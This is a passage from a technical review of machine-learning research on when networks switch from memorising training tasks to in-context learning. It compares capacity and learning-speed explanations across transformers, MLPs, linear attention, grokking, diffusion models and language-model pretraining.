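If memorising depends on higher-order statistics, the number of tasks, K, matters mainly because it affects those statistics. Chance deviations from a normal distribution shrink roughly as 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many tasks. Choosing the tasks deliberately to reduce these deviations should have a similar effect without adding more tasks.

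In an extreme case, Turnbull and Simon used only four tasks in 3 dimensions, with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which makes the tasks the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with a fixed random first layer learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly. It had not begun to memorise after nearly a billion training sequences, even though it had 65,536 trainable weights and the four tasks consist of only 12 numbers. That comparison is not decisive, because a network with fixed features cannot use its weights freely to store those numbers. The researchers also ran the experiment only once.

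Their experiment on transformers is better evidence. They trained a 12-layer network of width 256 on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt. Every set of tasks had a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. The sets differed mainly in their kurtosis.

| Set of 256 tasks | Size of the fourth-order statistics | What the transformer did after approaching ridge regression |
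|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Began to memorise first |
| Symmetric, with reduced kurtosis | 2.4 | Began to memorise later |
| Symmetric, with almost no kurtosis | 0.002 or less | Stayed close to ridge regression for the whole run |

The two symmetric sets give the cleanest comparison, since the random draws also had some skewness.

Capacity is a poor explanation for these differences. All three transformers had about 9.4 million parameters, and 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers. In a symmetric set, every task also appears with its sign reversed, so the network needs to store only half as many numbers. If storage were the obstacle, the symmetric sets should have been easier to memorise, but the transformers memorised them later or not at all.

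The same comparison is hard to reconcile with Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which predicts the switch to memorising from the loss gap and the size of a compressed file. A symmetric set compresses to about half the size, so the formula predicts an earlier switch unless the set's loss gap is much smaller. The switch seems to depend on how complicated a function the network must compute to use the stored tasks, which the file size does not measure.

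The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't determine the threshold. Raventós and colleagues' network of the same size had a threshold of about 16,000 random tasks, yet here 256 well-chosen tasks kept a transformer near ridge regression for 300,000 steps. The run was short, with 75,000 sequences per task, and the theory predicts that the transformer would eventually memorise through even higher-order statistics. Turnbull and Simon say that what matters is how closely the tasks follow a normal distribution, "not how many there are". For randomly drawn tasks, though, the number still largely determines how closely they follow it.

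Another of their results shows how such experiments can be misread. They trained networks with a fixed first layer on between 1 and 1,024 tasks in 8 dimensions, and stopped once each network had learned the degree-three terms. Learning the degree-five terms would have taken at least a hundred times more data. The error on new tasks matched the memorising predictor's with up to 4 tasks and improved until there were about 64. This improvement came from the tasks' mean and covariance approaching those of the whole distribution, not from a capacity limit or a race with memorising, even though it looks like the familiar change from memorising to in-context learning.

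### Networks made only of MLPs

A plain MLP can also learn in context if it receives the whole prompt at once. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) turned each prompt into a single vector, which has 81 numbers for eight examples and a query in 8 dimensions. Unlike the MLP inside a transformer, this network can compare the query with the examples directly.

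With a new task in every training sequence and enough computation, the MLPs came close to ridge regression, as transformers did. They did worse with long prompts, and on regression they failed to learn in context at all with more than 26 examples. MLP-Mixers, which alternate between combining numbers within a position and across positions, did not have this problem.

Tong and Pehlevan then trained all three types of network on limited sets of tasks. Each type followed the memorising predictor when K was small and switched quickly to ridge regression as K increased. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller K than the other two. On a classification task similar to Reddy's, all three again changed from memorising to in-context learning as the number of item classes grew, and plain MLPs needed the most classes to make the change.

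So the change does not require attention, or separate roles for attention and MLPs. Its cause is harder to identify. Transformers switched earlier, which could mean that attention makes in-context learning faster to acquire, as the kinetic explanation would suggest, or that the transformers had less capacity to memorise. Tong and Pehlevan compared architectures at equal computation and did not measure capacity.

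They would have had trouble doing so usefully. In a transformer, it makes some sense to take out the MLP, train it on the stored items and time its training, as Nguyen and Reddy did. In a network made only of MLPs, the same hidden units both compare the query with the examples and store information about the training tasks. The network's capacity for random labels is an upper limit on what all its weights could hold if they did nothing else. How much of that capacity is available for memorising depends on what the network has already learned to do with the prompt, and widening the network adds room for both memorising and processing the prompt. MLP capacity is still a property of the network, but it doesn't describe a separate store that could fill up and leave in-context learning to another part of the network.

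### Attention that cannot memorise

Linear attention is an example of a model that cannot represent the memorising predictor. It omits the normalising step of ordinary attention, and the version Lu and colleagues analysed also has no MLP. It essentially multiplies each example's input by its output, averages these products, and multiplies the average by one trainable matrix to estimate the task. In d dimensions, the model has d(d + 1) parameters. Its output contains only degree-three terms, like those kernel regression learns in its second phase.

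The model still treats training tasks and new ones differently when there are few training tasks. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gives a simple formula for the difference between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks, for long prompts and very many training sequences:

$$\text{gap}=\begin{cases}\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\left(1-\dfrac{K}{d}\right) & K<d\\[2ex] 0 & K>d\end{cases}$$

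Here ρ is the variance of the noise. The gap disappears once there are as many tasks as dimensions. Without noise, for example, 50 training tasks in 100 dimensions span only 50 directions, and the model learns nothing about the other 50. On average, half of a new task's squared length lies in those other directions, so the gap is 0.5.

In the low-diversity regime, which Lu and colleagues describe as tending towards memorisation, the model has learned which directions the tasks occupy rather than storing individual tasks. A model with 1,000 dimensions has about a million parameters, yet it could not produce the S-shaped memorising curve for even two tasks. More parameters of the same type would not help, because the limit is on the kind of function the model can compute.

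The capacity explanation holds in this extreme case, where a model that cannot memorise individual tasks learns a general method from very few of them. In 8 dimensions, the formula would put the change at 8 tasks, although it strictly applies only when d is large. Raventós and colleagues' main transformer changed over at more than 16,000. The two thresholds are defined by different criteria, but the size of the gap suggests that they mark different events. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention also cannot lose in-context learning after acquiring it, because it has no memorising solution to move on to. Ordinary transformers do lose it, so they evidently can reach a memorising solution.

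Training on too few prompts can produce another kind of memorisation in the same model. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) worked out exactly how the weights of linear attention change during training on a fixed set of prompts, each with its own task. With 10 dimensions, the model has 110 parameters. When they trained it on 10 prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose, but with 100 prompts, the test loss fell throughout training.

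Ten prompts supply only 10 answers for 110 parameters to fit, so the model can match them in many ways that do not help with new tasks. But 100 prompts are still slightly fewer than the parameters, and the model nevertheless generalised. Weight decay probably explains this, since it discourages the large weights that an exact fit may need. In a version without weight decay and with 100 parameters, the change to generalising came only after the number of prompts had passed 100. This is about as literal a capacity limit as one could ask for. (The simulations included random noise, which pushed the weights around in directions that the data left undetermined, so some of the poor performance below 100 prompts comes from the noise.)

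However, the model memorises the answer to each prompt. In the transformer experiments on regression, the tasks recur but with new prompts. Bai and Huang's limit concerns repeated training data, so we cannot use it to determine how many recurring tasks a transformer could store.

The choice of architecture also changes how well such models memorise. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer attention models on nonlinear tasks. One passes each input through a fixed nonlinear function before attention, and the other learns a nonlinear function that it applies afterwards. The model with the learned function usually needed fewer training prompts to reach a low error. The model with the fixed function could reach a lower error on the training tasks when there were few tasks and many prompts. In-context learning therefore doesn't require learned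 features, as Turnbull and Simon argue, but they can greatly reduce the number of training prompts it needs, and any race between memorisation and in-context learning depends on that number.

### When memorising helps

The assumption of separate circuits is also doubtful in some transformers. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the networks' strategies share parts while they compete, so training that improves a shared part for one strategy may help the other. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, by contrast, progress in memorising can only slow in-context learning.

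Tong and Pehlevan found a sign of such help in their classification task. Their networks typically first learn to guess between the two labels in the prompt, and only later learn which one belongs to the query. When the researchers drew new item classes for every sequence, leaving nothing to memorise, no network given 16 examples in the prompt got past guessing. With a large but fixed number of classes, networks could learn the full in-context solution, even though they could also have memorised the labels. Tong and Pehlevan think recurring classes make the solution easier to find, but they do not know how.

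Kirsch and colleagues similarly suggest that a little early memorising helps networks leave a long plateau. This is not a general rule, because Nguyen and Reddy's network learned in context even when they replaced all the items at every step. But where early memorising does help, making a dataset harder to memorise could delay in-context learning as well as memorisation. The threshold would then not depend only on which of two independent processes finishes first.

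### What the race account needs

The central claim of the kinetic explanation does not depend on separate circuits. Kernel regression has no specialised parts and can eventually memorise everything, yet it first passes through a solution that works well on new tasks. This only requires the general solution to be simpler for that learner. If training continues, in-context learning is then lost for the same reason, without one circuit having to displace another.

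The numerical predictions need stronger assumptions. Nguyen and Reddy used the speed at which an MLP memorises by itself to predict how the threshold grows with prompt length. This works only if the MLP memorises at about the same speed inside the transformer, where attention is also learning. Their explanation of how weight decay removes in-context learning also assumes that the network can shrink its attention weights without damaging what it has memorised.

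Kernel regression also does not easily explain why identical networks split near the threshold. A kernel method learns the low-degree terms on its way to memorising, so the order is the same in every run. In the labelling task, however, some networks memorise and never learn in context, so memorising must be able to remove most of the training error without building the in-context solution. The most obvious explanation is that the network has separate components for the two, though two sufficiently different uses of the same weights might also produce this result.

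Whether memorising and in-context learning use separate circuits may depend on the task. In linear regression, the memorising predictor contains an approximate version of ridge regression, so a network can learn one on the way to the other. In the labelling task, the labels are random, and a table of them does not contain a simpler version of the rule "find the matching item and copy its label". Turnbull and Simon suspect that their explanation extends beyond linear regression, but they have not shown it. For regression, the time an MLP takes to memorise random labels would probably predict the threshold poorly, since transformers of the same size took very different times to memorise different sets of 256 tasks.

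## Do the same limits appear in grokking, diffusion models and large language models?

Memorising also competes with generalising in networks that do arithmetic, generate images or predict ordinary text. In some of these cases it is easier to tell whether capacity or speed is responsible.

### Grokking

Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes fit their training examples perfectly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then learn to solve those too. Researchers call this grokking. Such a network has already memorised its training set, so a lack of memorisation capacity cannot explain why it later generalises.

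In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They explain grokking by the size of the weights a network needs to store the answers it has seen or to apply a general rule. The rule takes longer to learn, but it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the rule, which gradually replaces the stored answers.

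The size of the training set determines which solution needs smaller weights. A network that memorises needs larger weights for every extra example, while the rule already covers new examples. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which both solutions need equally large weights.

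To test this, they trained a network on all the sums until it had learned the rule, then continued training on only some of them. When the smaller set was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The critical size was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger decay makes both solutions more expensive. If weight decay worked by reducing the network's capacity, stronger decay should have ended memorisation at smaller datasets. (In linear regression, more weight decay did lower the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured, so relative cost alone probably doesn't explain that one.)

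The theory concerns which solution a network ends up with, not which it learns first. It also depends on weight decay, although grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect of training favours the more efficient solution in those cases. They also suggest that efficiency explains why weight decay preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' networks, but they did not test this.

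Song and Ye tested the role of capacity directly, using division modulo a prime number p. Many networks with more than enough capacity to store their training set generalised without any delay. If capacity were all that mattered, every network large enough to store its training set would have memorised it first, and so grokked.

They measured how long networks of each size took to learn division and to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. Grokking began close to the size at which memorising the labels became faster than learning division. Over ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the observed sizes were typically about 32% smaller.

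For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, whose labels contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters are enough to store the labels. But memorising becomes faster at about 240,000 parameters, according to their fitted formulas. Even after a 32% reduction, a network of that size has about three times the capacity it needs.

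The formulas also predicted that no size of network would consistently memorise first above p ≈ 168. This was only roughly right. Some networks still did so at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. Capacity alone does not explain such a limit, because a large enough network can always store the data.

### When text exceeds a model's capacity

The strongest evidence for a capacity explanation comes from language models trained on short texts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first had to separate what a model remembers about a particular text from what it knows about language in general. They compared the model with a reference model trained on much more text. For a text x, the number of memorised bits is

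$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to the text. These probabilities determine how far a model can compress the text. Suppose the reference model can compress a passage to 200 bits and the trained model can compress it to 150. The trained model has then memorised 50 bits. If it needs 220 bits, it has memorised nothing, however fluent it is.

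To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens (words or parts of words), which have no general pattern to learn. With 2,048 possible tokens, each sequence contains 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The researchers treat these figures as lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

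They then trained models on 64-token passages from the web. As the dataset's size approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new passages rose. Once the dataset contained more information than the model could store, this loss fell rapidly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this makes it generalise.

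The researchers had measured capacity separately, on random data, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Training time may still have contributed, since the model saw each example fewer times when the dataset was larger. One model memorised only about 80% and 55% of the usual number of bits on the two largest sets of random sequences, and the researchers expected longer training to close the gap.

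However, this kind of generalisation is not in-context learning. The models got better at predicting ordinary text they had not seen, and general knowledge stored in the weights is enough for that. Even a table of which words tend to follow which would help predict new passages, although it uses only the last word of the prompt. Morris and colleagues did not test for in-context learning, which would require presenting an unfamiliar pattern and checking whether the model can continue it.

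The two changes also happen at very different fractions of capacity. Performance on new text improved when the data filled the model's capacity, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, in-context learning took over when memorising the labels would have used an estimated 2% to 7% of the MLP's capacity.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. If it minimised its training loss perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues asked why models rarely do this in practice.

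They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Memorised images began to appear after about 300 training steps per photograph. The table applies these two figures to different dataset sizes.

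| Training photographs | Steps until images are good | Steps until memorised images appear |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 333 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |

When trained on more than about 333 photographs, the network goes through a period when it generates good new images and has not yet begun to copy its training photographs. With 32,768 photographs, the loss on new images was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

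A network usually sees each example less often when the dataset is larger, which was a major cause of the transition in the Markov chain experiments with major and minor tasks. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out as the cause here by using the whole dataset in every step, so that all networks had seen each photograph equally often. Memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of photographs. They argue that this happens because the function a network must compute to reproduce its training images becomes more irregular as images are added, and networks learn smooth functions first. Turnbull and Simon explain kernel regression in a similar way, with low-degree polynomials in place of smooth functions.

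Wider diffusion models learned to generate good images sooner and also memorised their training data sooner, by the same factor. The dataset size at which the two times are equal therefore hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters. This might explain why widening Raventós and colleagues' base network did not raise its task threshold. If extra width speeds up memorising and in-context learning equally, it doesn't change which happens first, but nobody has measured both speeds in those networks.

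Diffusion models should also have an upper threshold set by capacity, like the one Gibson and colleagues found for Markov chains. In a simplified model with a fixed random first layer, the threshold is where the training set contains as many numbers as the model has trainable weights. For the image networks, Bonnaire and colleagues infer a limit from theory and earlier work. In their own experiments, the boundary moves to larger datasets as training continues, and they expect it to stop moving eventually.

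### Rare items

In natural text, unlike in most of the artificial datasets in this debate, some words are extremely common and most are rare. Rare words also come in bursts. For example, a surname that occurs once in a million words overall may occur ten times in one article.

Chan and colleagues varied the burstiness of the training data and the number of classes in their character-labelling task. In a bursty training sequence, three of the eight labelled examples belonged to the query's class. Another class also appeared three times, so the network could not just choose the most common label. Raising the proportion of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced memorisation. Having many classes also helped, but in-context learning emerged only when the data had both properties.

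In these experiments, every class was equally common, and no network was good at both memorising and in-context learning. The researchers then made the class frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the class of rank r occurs in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}.$$

With 12,800 equally common classes (α = 0), the network learned in context but did not memorise. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it did well on both tests, though it memorised only common classes. At higher values, in-context learning declined. When α is 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, so learning anything else would do little to reduce the training loss.

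The rare classes keep memorisation incomplete even in a network with unlimited capacity. The table assumes that such a network memorises any class after seeing it 100 times, and gives the calculated share of new training examples that belong to classes it has not yet memorised.

| Examples seen | All 12,800 classes equally common | Zipf's law with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 25% |
| 2 million | 0% | 19% |
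| 4 million | 0% | 12% |
| 8 million | 0% | 5% |
| 13 million | 0% | 0% |

When all classes are equally frequent, the network finishes memorising them at about the same time, and after that in-context learning can no longer reduce its loss. Under Zipf's law, the network memorises the common classes early but needs ten times as many examples to finish. Until then, in-context learning can still reduce its loss on the rest. Natural text has a practically unlimited supply of rare names and phrases, so the model never memorises them all. Nguyen and Reddy's theory gives the same result.

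In Chan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance for every value of α. Lack of capacity probably isn't the reason. The labels of 12,800 classes contain about 175,000 bits, and their transformer had about 590,000 parameters without the image encoder. At 2 bits per parameter, the labels would use about 15% of its capacity. Basareh and colleagues found that the network size needed to memorise facts grew similarly for skewed and uniform data when every training step included every fact. Skewed data seem to delay memorisation because rare items appear so seldom, not because they need more capacity.

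### In-context learning during real pretraining

Large language models cannot memorise all their training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token. But this does not show that running out of capacity causes in-context learning to appear, and the timing suggests that it doesn't.

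In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and many published intermediate versions. One test presents ten random tokens followed by an eleventh, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and the model has to supply the eleventh. The order is random, so the model cannot have memorised it.

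At the end of training, models with 410 million or more parameters succeeded at least 98% of the time. In all of them, the ability first appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, out of 143,000. Each step uses about 2 million tokens, so by step 1,000 a model has seen about 2 billion. The capacity figure of Morris and colleagues gives the 410-million-parameter model room for 0.7 bits per token at that point, and the 12-billion-parameter model room for about 20. Ordinary text costs even a good language model a few bits per token. The largest model could therefore have stored everything it had read so far, the smaller one could not, and both learned to copy in the same interval. (The published versions are too far apart to reveal a difference of less than a factor of two.)

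Pythia's 14-million-parameter model has by far the least room for its training data, but it succeeded on only 3% of these sequences. Running out of capacity is evidently not enough to produce even this simple form of in-context learning. The early timing fits the kinetic explanation better, since by step 1,000 the models had seen most passages only once and had little chance to memorise them. But Niu and colleagues did not change how fast the models memorised, so they did not test this explanation directly.

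In-context learning in these language models depends partly on what they have stored. They copied common tokens more accurately than rare ones. The gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and then persisted, even in the largest models. Harder tasks, such as translating a word after a few examples, improved gradually with training and model size, so in-context learning does not emerge at a single moment in a language model.

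*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar sequence in two OLMo-2 models. Both could already copy a repeated label in the earliest versions tested, after 21 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 42 billion for the 7-billion-parameter one. The ability to choose a label according to the query's class appeared much later and only in the larger model, which had it after 630 billion tokens and still had it after 3.9 trillion. This ability did not fade within the run, whereas in-context learning often fades in small networks that see the same tasks repeatedly. The tests used only thirty prompts of each kind.

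*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the mechanisms for word-for-word recall in Pythia models form early, and that later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories. It concludes that memorisation and generalisation appear in parallel. A single race between the two is therefore a poor description of a whole language model, though it may still describe how the model learns a particular task.

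*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models rely on their training or on examples in the prompt by reversing the examples' labels, such as marking favourable film reviews "negative". A model that relies on its training still answers "positive" for a favourable review, while one that follows the examples answers "negative". Models often switched back and forth between the two during training. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the familiar labels, while large ones often followed the examples. In the small networks described earlier, by contrast, extra capacity usually favoured memorising. But this test measures which source of information a model uses, and the "memorised" association between happy words and positive reviews is itself a useful generalisation.

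The context length used in training also affects memorisation. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the context length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions answered from memory peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then declined. The researchers argue that training does less to store information in a model's weights when the same information is available in its context. In further experiments, relevant context shifted the training signal from the MLPs towards attention.

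The decline occurred at every size from 20 million to 750 million parameters, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. This result does not necessarily contradict Nguyen and Reddy's finding that longer prompts favour memorising, because a longer prompt in their task only adds irrelevant items around the same single copy of the query, while a longer context in a book usually contains more useful information. When Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the sequences long but removed the distant context, both the initial improvement and the later decline disappeared.

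### What counts as a task in text?

Both explanations require a value for K, the number of distinct tasks, to give a definite prediction for language models, but text is not divided into tasks. A sentence about the capital of France is an example of English grammar, a fact about France and perhaps a quiz format, and a model can memorise one of these while generalising from another.

Even with a purely statistical definition, K depends on how much preceding text one counts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) argues that language models cannot memorise the statistics of long token sequences, because the data needed grow exponentially with length. They can plausibly store the statistics of short sequences, then use the prompt to weight each earlier token's influence on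 the prediction. In that case, in-context learning depends on memorised information, so it does not simply compete with memorisation.

Unequal task frequencies add a further difficulty, because a corpus with a million tasks that mostly occur once should affect a model very differently from one in which all million occur equally often. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic training to involve many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, whereas their theory of grokking depends on a clear gap between two groups of circuits.

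The experiments that best separate capacity from speed in small networks widen only the MLPs, slow down only the attention layers, or add tasks while keeping the data per task fixed. None of these pretraining studies repeats them. One practical test would be to mix a known number of invented item–label pairs into ordinary pretraining text. K would then be known exactly for one task, and researchers could check whether that task's threshold varies with the size of the MLPs or with the time the model needs to memorise the pairs.
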